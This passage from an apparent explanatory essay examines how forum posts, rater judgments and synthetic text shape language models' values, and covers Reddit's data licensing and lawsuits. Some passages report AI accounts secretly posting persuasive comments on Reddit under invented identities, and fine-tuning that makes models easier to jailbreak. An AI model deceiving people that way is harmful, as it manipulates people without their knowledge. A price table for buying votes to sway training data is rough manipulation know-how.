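The researchers started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and built two sets. The "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. All the models, including the originals used for comparison, then trained on the same 5,000 example answers, so that a bad score would not simply mean that a model had lost the ability to follow instructions.

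The clearest result was a decline in Llama 3 8B's reasoning. The model was tested on grade-school science questions and had to reason in writing before it answered. Its accuracy fell from 72.1 percent with no junk in the training posts to 71.2 percent with 20 percent junk, 69.3 percent with 50, 64.1 percent with 80, and 57.2 percent when all the posts were junk. In most of the failures after junk training, the model skipped the reasoning and gave only an answer, a habit it could plausibly have learned from posts of fewer than 30 tokens.

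The table gives more results for this model. Higher scores are better for the first two tests and for agreeableness, and lower scores are better for the others.

| Test | Original model | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
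| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The personality scores come from a multiple-choice test in which the model picks what to do in everyday scenarios.

All four models scored 4 to 15 points lower on reasoning and 2 to 11 points lower on agreeableness after training on junk posts than after training on control posts. They were also more willing to go along with harmful requests, although in one model the difference was only about 1 point.

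### The control posts changed the model too

Training on long posts that nobody had liked raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half the rise from training on short, popular posts. Popularity and shortness can therefore explain at most the remaining 36 points. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk. It was 39.3 at 20 percent, 29.4 at 50 percent and 74.1 at 80 percent.

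The other three models showed no similar jump. After junk posts, their psychopathy scores were 1.1, 2.1 and 12.2, compared with 0.3, 0.8 and 4.4 after control posts. One of them, Qwen3 4B, had started at 21.5, and both kinds of post lowered its score. Since the large jump occurred in only one version of Llama, these results don't show that popular posts generally make models callous.

Two further comparisons help separate the effect of social content from the effect of any extra training. Xing and colleagues trained the same Llama model on randomly chosen posts from X, which are closer to what a developer would collect, and on ordinary web pages from C4, a cleaned web crawl.

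| Test | Random posts | Clean web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions with reasoning | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Finding information in long texts | 76.4 | 90.3 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 83.1 | 75.2 |

Random posts harmed reasoning on this test no more than clean web pages did, but they harmed the model's use of long texts much more and its safety somewhat more. The researchers report no personality scores for these two versions, so we don't know whether clean web pages would also have raised the psychopathy score.

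Xing and colleagues also varied length and popularity separately. Choosing posts only for shortness raised the risk on harmful requests by 28.6 points over its control, while choosing them only for popularity raised it by 6.4. Popularity hurt reasoning more, lowering it by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for shortness. So the loss of safety may have had more to do with the length of the posts than with the values of the people who liked them.

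Content could still have played a part. The popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, which fits the evidence that engagement ranking promotes anger. Xing and colleagues treat this as a possible but untested cause. When they used GPT-4o-mini to sort posts by quality, instead of by length and popularity, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Reasoning recovered fully once a fifth of the posts were of good quality.

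Larger models may be less affected by junk training. Llama 3 70B lost about 5 points on the harder science questions and 2 on the easier ones after it. But the only comparison was with the original model, so some or all of this loss could come from the extra training itself rather than the junk content.

### How far repair succeeded

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the damaged Llama model by training it on up to 50,000 example answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts. Separately, they trained it on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web pages, followed by example answers. Adding example answers helped more than adding web pages.

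The best repaired models still fell short of the original by 17.3 points on reasoning, 9 points on long texts and 17.4 points on harmful requests. Of the losses in the first table, repair recovered more than half on long texts, about a third on harmful requests and very little on reasoning.

The original model is a demanding standard, though, because training on the control posts had also lowered the model's scores by 4 to 7 points on each of these tests. The repair data was also deliberately general. The experiment shows that ordinary instruction training doesn't undo the damage, but a developer who wanted to restore a model's refusals would train it on refusals. Xing and colleagues don't report the remaining gaps for the personality scores, so we can't tell whether the psychopathy result would have persisted after repair.

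### Political text from Reddit and from the news

An experiment with politically sorted text gives more direct evidence about values. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. Reddit and news sites each supplied a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning collection. The researchers first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text.

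They measured the result with the political compass test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Because RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, they had it fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

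The most striking change came from training on left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other changes were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. News text moved the economic score more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that news sites cover the economy more, while political argument on social media concentrates on social issues.

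Training for longer or on more text did not push the model to the extremes of the scale. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate attempts to build a fanatical model, but it also suggests that the 6-point shift was unusual.

Questionnaire scores matter only if models that score differently also behave differently, so Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. On hate against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate against white people, the left-leaning version scored 85.1 and the right-leaning version scored 86.9.

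The researchers conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups, although the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text was the worst of the four partisan models at detecting hate against men. Differences of about 2 points are small, but they could affect many posts on a large platform.

These two studies support the claim that social content changes a model. They don't show how large the change would be in a current assistant, which is trained on trillions of tokens, only some of them from forums, and then goes through a long post-training.

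### Whose answers do models give after post-training?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of this question, compared nine models with the American public. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the probability that each model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

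For a question with N possible answers in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the match between a model and a group is:

match = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

OpenAI's davinci had only pretraining, while text-davinci-003 had also trained on human feedback. Their average scores for several groups were:

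| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The groups that the models matched most closely did change in that direction, but the newer model matched every group in the table less well than the older one did, including liberals, the group it matched best.

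Much of the fall occurred because text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 percent of its probability to a single answer, while people in every group disagree with one another. On contentious topics, it converged on the most common answer among liberals and moderates. One would expect this if training on human feedback turns a majority preference into a near-certainty, as it did in the earlier calculation with Dana's 70 and 30 readers.

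The score is also higher for models that have no clear opinion. Suppose the public divides 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four answers. A model that picks each answer equally often has a distance of 0.5 and a match of 0.83, while a model that always gives the public's most common answer has a distance of 1 and a match of 0.67. So the pretrained models' higher scores are weak evidence that those models had absorbed the opinions of the public or anyone else.

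Human feedback did not always have this effect. A model from another company, AI21 Labs, still resembled the pretrained models after feedback training. The researchers also could not see exactly how the companies had built each model, so davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in other ways.

More recent assistants also give a narrower range of answers than people do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. They scored the models' answers on the ten Schwartz values, along with the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Most models were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

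Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. The comparison is a little unfair, since one person answering the same questions many times would also vary less than a whole country. But the low variation matters if people use a model as a stand-in for a population, or if millions of users get their advice from the same few models.

Zhang and colleagues blame current alignment methods for this narrow range, but also say that these methods fail to overwrite a model's own preferences. For example, they report that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeat the same wrong answer when predicting emojis. This shows stubbornness, but it can't show which preferences survived post-training, because it doesn't compare a model before and after. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim in their title, *Post-training makes large language models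 less human-like*.

A model's survey answers may also poorly reflect what it tells users as an assistant. The feedback-trained models that Santurkar and colleagues tested had learned to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but they refused to answer the multiple-choice questions only 1 or 2 percent of the time.

### How quickly curated examples change the answers

Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by having their models answer in free text at many points during post-training. They found that training on example answers set a model's stance very early. A Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations became much more neutral about immigration, and it came close to its peak neutrality after 9 percent of the training.

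The model seems to have copied the stance of its training examples. Of the conversations relevant to the test questions, 72 percent were neutral. In Alpaca, the machine-generated dataset that made models more supportive, 67 percent of the relevant examples were supportive.

Standard preference data then changed little, and the researchers wanted to know whether the methods or the data were responsible. They made 9,453 new pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it, and trained the Llama model to prefer the supportive replies. On immigration, the effect depended on the method:

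| Method | How it works | Change in supportive answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Uses a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour | None |
| SimPO | Learns directly from the pairs and stops once the better reply is ahead by a set margin | +15 points |
| DPO | Learns directly from the pairs, measuring change against the earlier model | +53 points |

PPO also changed the model more when the penalty was weaker. The data was part of the explanation, since clear contrasts in it let DPO change the model's answers a great deal. But when the researchers reversed the labels to reward opposition to immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way, because the model had rarely opposed immigration after training on the example answers.

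This is good evidence that curated training changes answers, but because the study left out pretraining, it can't show what happened to any tendency the models already had. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and others, which reports that example answers play a similar role in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

### Does the earlier tendency disappear?

A simple calculation shows why a change in answers can't settle this. Suppose that pretraining contributes an amount b to the log-odds that a model mocks Dana, and post-training contributes an amount c:

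log-odds of mockery = b + c

One model learned from hostile forums and has b = 1, so without post-training it would mock her 73 percent of the time. Post-training adds c = −4, which lowers the rate to 5 percent. Another model learned from gentler text and has b = −3, so it mocks her 5 percent of the time without any correction. If both models then train on something unrelated, and this removes half of what post-training contributed, the rate rises to 27 percent in the first model and stays at 5 percent in the second.

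Real networks don't keep the two contributions in separate places, but the example shows that to test for removal, researchers have to disturb the post-training and see whether the old behaviour returns.

Some results suggest that further training often weakens a model's safeguards, even when the new data is harmless. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on clean web pages with no social media posts, its risk score on harmful requests rose from 61.4 to 75.2. In the chemistry experiment by Minder and colleagues, training on an unrelated subject also made models much easier to jailbreak. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic replies but leaves it in place.

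These results show that refusals are fragile, which is slightly different from showing that values learned from forums return. A model that has the relevant knowledge and a habit of following instructions can answer a harmful request even if it never trained on a hostile forum.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The Llama-based models favoured agency, which in psychology means competence and the pursuit of one's own goals, while the Gemma-based models favoured communion, which covers warmth and concern for others.

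The difference remained when both kinds of reward model were trained in the same way on identical preference data, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models. It also persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. A developer who uses such a reward model could therefore transfer a leaning from one model's pretraining to another model.

This is the strongest evidence here that curated training can leave an earlier value in place. But it is only weak evidence about social networks, because Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides their share of forum text.

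*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pretraining alone gives a model separate internal directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Post-training altered these directions selectively, in ways that differed between model families. This supports the view that post-training adjusts what a model has already learned in pretraining. But a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without valuing either, and it would need to recognise cruelty even to object to it.

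Whether a value survives also depends on what the later training contains. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training in general helpfulness weakened the concern for animals that models had learned in midtraining, while training in coding preserved it.

None of these studies repeats another's design, and most use models of at most a few billion parameters, so the evidence for each result is limited. A better test would pretrain two models that differ only in their forum text, give them identical post-training, and then disturb both to see whether the tendency returns. Li and colleagues carried out the first part of this experiment, but they were studying correction rather than the tendency's return.

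### Should developers filter out toxic forum text?

Li and colleagues argue that including some toxic text in pretraining data can make a model easier to correct, although the usual advice is to remove such text so that the model doesn't learn to imitate it.

Their argument starts with how networks store concepts. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

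entanglement of concept i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for medical vocabulary by 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from medical vocabulary. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units. In a tiny artificial network, concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap.

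The researchers then pretrained models of about 1 billion parameters on C4, adding 0 to 25 percent text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for hostile and unrestricted discussions. They kept the amount of clean C4 text constant and trained each mixture twice. More 4chan text made the models better at recognising toxic statements, and a moderate amount also improved their score on a test of general knowledge.

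Without any correction, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text. The researchers then steered the models by finding the internal direction for toxicity and pushing each model's activity away from it during text generation. With steering, toxicity was lowest in models whose pretraining data contained about 10 percent 4chan text, and it rose above that share.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to the question of filtering, because they tested only small models, one forum and one kind of harm. Steering also works only while it is switched on, and it doesn't change what the model learned in training. In the terms of the earlier calculation, they made b worse to get a more effective c. If the correction fails or someone leaves it out, the model pretrained with 4chan text is more toxic than the one without it. This is the best argument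 for filtering early, especially for developers who release a model and can't control how others use it.

Filtering also has drawbacks. A model that has rarely seen abuse may fail to recognise it, which matters if a platform wants to use the model for moderation. Li and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which filtering out toxic text also lowered performance on most kinds of question answering.

Developers can also keep the bad text and add good examples, which helped more than filtering did for Tice and colleagues, or comments like those of Minder and colleagues. In Dana's thread, a developer could keep the insults and add a sentence explaining why they are unfair. None of the studies described here directly compares these methods with filtering on the same forum text.

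A toxicity filter would miss many of the values in forum text. Feng and colleagues removed hateful posts from their data, but left-leaning Reddit text still moved RoBERTa's social score by 6 points. To prevent that kind of shift by filtering, a developer would have to decide which political opinions to delete. Feng and colleagues warn that this risks censorship and could exclude people from political participation.

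## What does each source cost, who may use it, and who can tamper with it?

Reddit no longer gives its forum text to companies for free. In 2023 it began charging for commercial use of its API, the channel through which programs read the site, and in 2024 it sold licences to Google and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said at a Fast Company conference that "Commercial use of our data requires commercial terms," according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data*.

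### What the prices leave out

Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*. OpenAI and Reddit haven't published the price of their deal, which press reports have put at about $70 million.

Reddit's accounts allow a rough check. The company counts licensing as "other revenue", together with smaller items such as subscriptions. This category brought in $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Drops As Soft Q4 Revenue Guidance, Search Traffic Decline*. Reddit (2025) reported $36 million for the same quarter a year earlier. At the 2026 rate, all the licences together can't be worth more than $192 million a year. Advertising brought in more than 17 times as much as the whole category.

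The price of Google's licence may soon change. The licence was close to expiring in July 2026, and Reddit executives had reportedly discussed whether to renew it, because Google's AI-written search answers give people less reason to visit Reddit.

The $60 million is also a poor guide to what data about values is worth. Google gets cooking tips and jokes along with the moral arguments and must still pay to sort them, and the people who wrote the posts receive nothing.

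Paid judgments have a clearer unit price. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) report that a ChatGPT label costs less than $0.003, about a thirtieth as much as a crowdworker's. That implies a simple human label costs roughly nine cents.

Comparing two long replies takes more time. If a rater earns $12 an hour and needs two minutes per comparison, each comparison costs 40 cents. A dataset the size of Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons, would then cost about $93,000 in wages. Estimating how people divide over a single prompt to within 5 percentage points takes 84 judges and would cost about $34. These figures exclude platform fees, translation, question design and any careless work that the researchers have to discard.

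Generated text is far cheaper than comparisons collected from people. If a model costs 50 cents per million tokens to run, $500 buys either a billion tokens or 1,250 comparisons at 40 cents each. But the comparisons contain new information about what people prefer, while the generated text only expresses what its developers had already decided.

Generation can also be a small part of a project's cost. Tice and colleagues produced about 11 billion tokens, which would cost $5,500 at that assumed rate. Each training run took around 20,000 hours on H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, and would cost $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Neither figure includes the work of choosing the values or repeating failed attempts.

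### Who agreed to what

When Dana joined Reddit, she accepted its user agreement. Under it, users keep ownership of what they write and give Reddit a non-exclusive licence to it, according to passages quoted by SerpApi (2026), a scraping company that Reddit is suing. Reddit can therefore license her post to Google without asking her again. She wrote the post to find out whether she had behaved badly, and she may never have thought about AI training. The post also describes Tom's home and his anger, though he agreed to none of this.

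A recruited rater comes much closer to giving informed consent, because she knows that someone is collecting her judgments, receives payment and can stop. Still, she usually agrees to a general purpose such as "research" or "improving AI systems", and doesn't get to approve the resulting model. The thirty people in the earlier example who preferred practical advice might object to an assistant that was trained on their answers but never gave practical advice.

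Of all the contributors, professionals who write model answers know best how their text will be used, and they sell it under a contract. Because they follow a guideline, the values in the text may not be their own. Synthetic documents have no human writer to ask for consent, but the company that supplies the model that generates them may restrict what customers do with its output. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit using output to develop competing models. The model also learned from other people's text, and those people may not have consented to that use.

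### Reddit's suits against Anthropic and Perplexity

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco on 4 June 2025 for allegedly scraping posts to train Claude without a licence. Its five claims include breach of contract and unfair competition, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copyright. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court on 30 March 2026, as Mondaq's *State Tort And Contract Claims Not Preempted By Federal Copyright Act* (2026) explains. One reason was that Reddit's user agreement restricts scraping for commercial use, which goes beyond what copyright law requires.

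In September 2026 a San Francisco judge largely rejected Anthropic's attempt to dismiss Reddit's scraping suit, according to *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit* (Berg, 2026). *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the claims for breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition survived, and that Reddit may rewrite two others. (The article places the ruling in federal court, but the case had already returned to state court.) The judge has not decided whether Anthropic is liable.

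In its case against Perplexity, an AI search company, Reddit alleges that Perplexity obtained posts indirectly, through three scraping companies, including SerpApi, that got around Google's protections and copied the posts from its search results. US copyright law prohibits bypassing some technical barriers. In July 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition but let Reddit try to prove that the companies had conspired to bypass Google's protections, according to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*. On 3 December, Koenig (2026) reported in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that the judge had also largely refused to release Oxylabs, a Lithuanian scraping company, from the suit.

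A different judge dismissed a similar case that Google had brought against SerpApi, though Google may file again. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, argues that Reddit's suit has an even weaker basis, because users hold the copyright in their posts and SerpApi scraped Google. The New York judge thought Reddit's case was stronger in one respect, because Reddit alleged that its licence with Google expressly forbids some uses of the data, while Google had referred only in general terms to its licences for copyrighted material.

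Both sides claim to speak for users. Reddit says it is protecting their conversations, and SerpApi accuses it of selling them without users' knowledge or consent. *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a scraping company went further in October 2026, defending antitrust claims against Reddit by arguing that the posts belong to users. Dana has no say whichever side wins, because developers will need Reddit's permission if Reddit wins and nobody's if the scrapers do.

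### Public posts in Europe

Posts contain personal data, so European regulators require a company to have a legal basis for processing them. Consent is one such basis, and another is a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh.

Meta planned to train on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, but paused in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that legitimate interest can justify training in some cases. Meta then gave users a form to object and went ahead in May 2025. A German consumer organisation sought an emergency injunction, but the higher regional court in Cologne refused it after a preliminary examination.

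The Irish regulator was tougher on X. In August 2024 it went to court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train X's chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 the regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training.

Meta treats anyone who doesn't object as having given permission. Dana could object by filling in the form, but Tom would first have to learn that someone had written about him.

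### Researchers who can't pay, and users who delete

Huffman says Reddit still gives researchers and universities free access, but Reddit decides who qualifies, and access for everyone else is narrowing. In October 2026 the company announced that it would move towards requiring people to log in to see the site, starting with tests in some countries outside the United States. Huffman said one reason was to protect Reddit's data. The change should strengthen the company's contract claims against scrapers, since a scraper with an account has accepted the user agreement.

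Researchers without approval can use published datasets, which are free but become outdated. The AITA stories in ANECDOTES, for instance, end in April 2019. PRISM and Community Alignment are also public, and Tice and colleagues share their synthetic documents and models. A small laboratory can therefore study all three kinds of data, but it can produce new synthetic text much more easily than it can collect new forum posts.

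Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, has said that the company's licences protect users' right to delete what they wrote. A licensee can remove a deleted post from its files and leave it out of the next training run. Correcting a model already trained on the post is harder, because the training slightly changed many of the model's internal numbers, and developers have no reliable way to undo those changes except by retraining the model without the post.

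Copies of a deleted post may also survive. The bot that preserves the original wording of AITA stories keeps Dana's text on the forum after she deletes it, and a developer who has already counted the verdicts no longer needs the post.

National Law Review reports that the judge in the Anthropic case cited Claude's statement that it did not know whether scraped user data had been deleted. A chatbot generally has no way of knowing this, so the statement is weak evidence about Anthropic's files. But the judge only had to decide whether Reddit's allegations were enough for the case to continue.

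Researchers can more easily accommodate a paid rater who withdraws, provided the dataset links each answer to a person, because they can delete her answers before the next training run. The published helpful-and-harmless data lacks these links, so nobody could find a particular rater's answers in it.

### What it costs to buy a verdict

Honest voters already distort vote counts by following one another, and people who buy votes distort them deliberately. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an article in a small online outlet, reports that on 2 November 2026 sellers advertised upvotes for 2 cents, downvotes for 1 cent and custom comments from established accounts for 20 cents.

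Those prices give a rough idea of how exposed each use of forum data is:

| Goal | What the buyer needs | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Get a link past WebText's threshold of 3 karma | 2 upvotes | $0.04 |
| Make a new "He'll get over it" beat the apology in Dana's advice thread under SHP's rule | 1 comment, 40 upvotes | $1.00 |
| Turn the 140 to 60 split on Dana's AITA thread into a tie | 80 comments | $16.00 |

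Counting commenters is much safer than relying on upvotes, though $16 is still not much. SHP's timing rule offers little protection, because the buyer can comment late. These figures assume every purchase gets past Reddit's defences, so the real cost is probably higher. They also aren't evidence that anyone has bought votes to change a model's values.

The documented motive for tampering is commercial. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands planting disguised advertisements on Reddit so that chatbots will mention them. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its cat feeder might well post a reply to Dana.

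Machine-written comments can also change people's minds. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, where posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Over about four months the accounts posted 1,783 comments, some under invented identities such as that of a rape survivor. According to Novaknown, replies tailored to the poster changed minds 18 percent of the time and generic ones 17 percent, against about 3 percent for human commenters. The other users reportedly didn't notice. A developer who used deltas to select comments from that period would have favoured the AI-written ones.

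### Reddit's countermeasures in 2026

In March 2026 Reddit began requiring accounts to prove that a person is behind them, for example with a passkey or a face scan, but only if they look suspicious, perhaps because they post too fast. Novaknown also cites a report that Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day. From this and the price lists, it concludes that a significant share of what people read on Reddit is probably fake. That may be true, but we can't tell from removals how many fake accounts remain.

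An older case gives a better idea of the detection rate. In 2018 Reddit identified 944 accounts linked to a Russian influence operation. Reddit's ordinary moderation had already caught 145 of the 282 accounts that had earned any karma, or about half.

Verifying that an account belongs to a person also doesn't show who wrote its posts. Reddit's rules allow people to post text from a chatbot, and Huffman indicated at the Fast Company conference that he would leave it to users to downvote such posts, as Search Engine Journal reports. This may work against clumsy writing, but it is less promising against text that readers can't recognise as a chatbot's, or against someone who buys votes.

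### When models learn from models

Machine-written posts can pass any leaning in one model to its successors, even if nobody intended to spread it. An assistant is trained on forum text, users paste its answers into the forum, and a crawler collects those answers to train the next model.

Suppose 30 percent of human commenters would defend people like Dana. Suppose also that each assistant exaggerates the majority view, so that its odds of defending her are the square of the odds in its training text. The first assistant defends her about 16 percent of the time. If later assistants train only on their predecessors' comments, the figure falls to 3 percent for the second and 0.1 percent for the third.

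Human comments prevent this complete loss. If people write half of each new set of comments, the share defending Dana falls to 23 percent, then 19, and settles at about 17, which is little more than half the real share.

Experiments that weren't about values have found a similar pattern. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained on earlier models' output lose the rarer kinds of content first. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) avoided the collapse by keeping the original human data and adding generated data to it. Developers who use forum data can likewise keep archives from before chatbots became common, though those archives also preserve the opinions of their time.

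### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Paying people for their judgments doesn't guarantee that the judgments come from a human. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked crowdworkers to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

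A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated LLM use at around 30 percent when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. More recently, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34 percent of participants said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions.

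These tasks all involved writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort. People who only click on the better of two replies have less reason to consult one, so the rate for preference data could be much lower. Chatbot use could still matter a great deal. Suppose 70 percent of raters would fault Dana, but 30 percent of all raters, whatever their own view, paste her story into a chatbot that always takes the user's side. Only 49 percent of the recorded verdicts would then fault her, which reverses the majority. Recruiting more raters in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

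Fully automated participants are another risk. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks meant to catch careless or fake participants. Researchers can interview people by video or in person instead, but they then lose much of the savings of online work.

### Who can look, and who can change the values

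Anyone can read Dana's thread, at least until Reddit requires a login. It is much harder to find out whether a company trained on it, which filter it passed and how much weight it received. Open projects such as Olmo 3 publish their corpora, but most commercial developers don't.

| Source | What outsiders can usually inspect | Who can change its values on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Social network data | The posts, but not a company's selection from them | Users, vote buyers, moderators, the platform and the developer who filters the text |
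| Elicited data | Academic datasets, but not most companies' own | Whoever recruits the raters or writes the questions, and raters who coordinate |
| Authored data | Sometimes the principles, but seldom the training text | The developer, and whoever controls the model that writes the text |

Outsiders can also publish web pages to influence a future model, which is a risk for any corpus that includes open-web text.

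Changing the values expressed on a forum takes many accounts and leaves traces that other people may notice. Authored data is harder for outsiders to tamper with but easier for insiders, because one employee who edits the writing model's instructions can alter millions of documents in an afternoon.

Publishing the principles is only a partial safeguard. Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec and see which rules changed. But a reader who has only the principles can't tell whether the training documents follow them. Tice and colleagues' documents are public, so a reader can check a sample of them.
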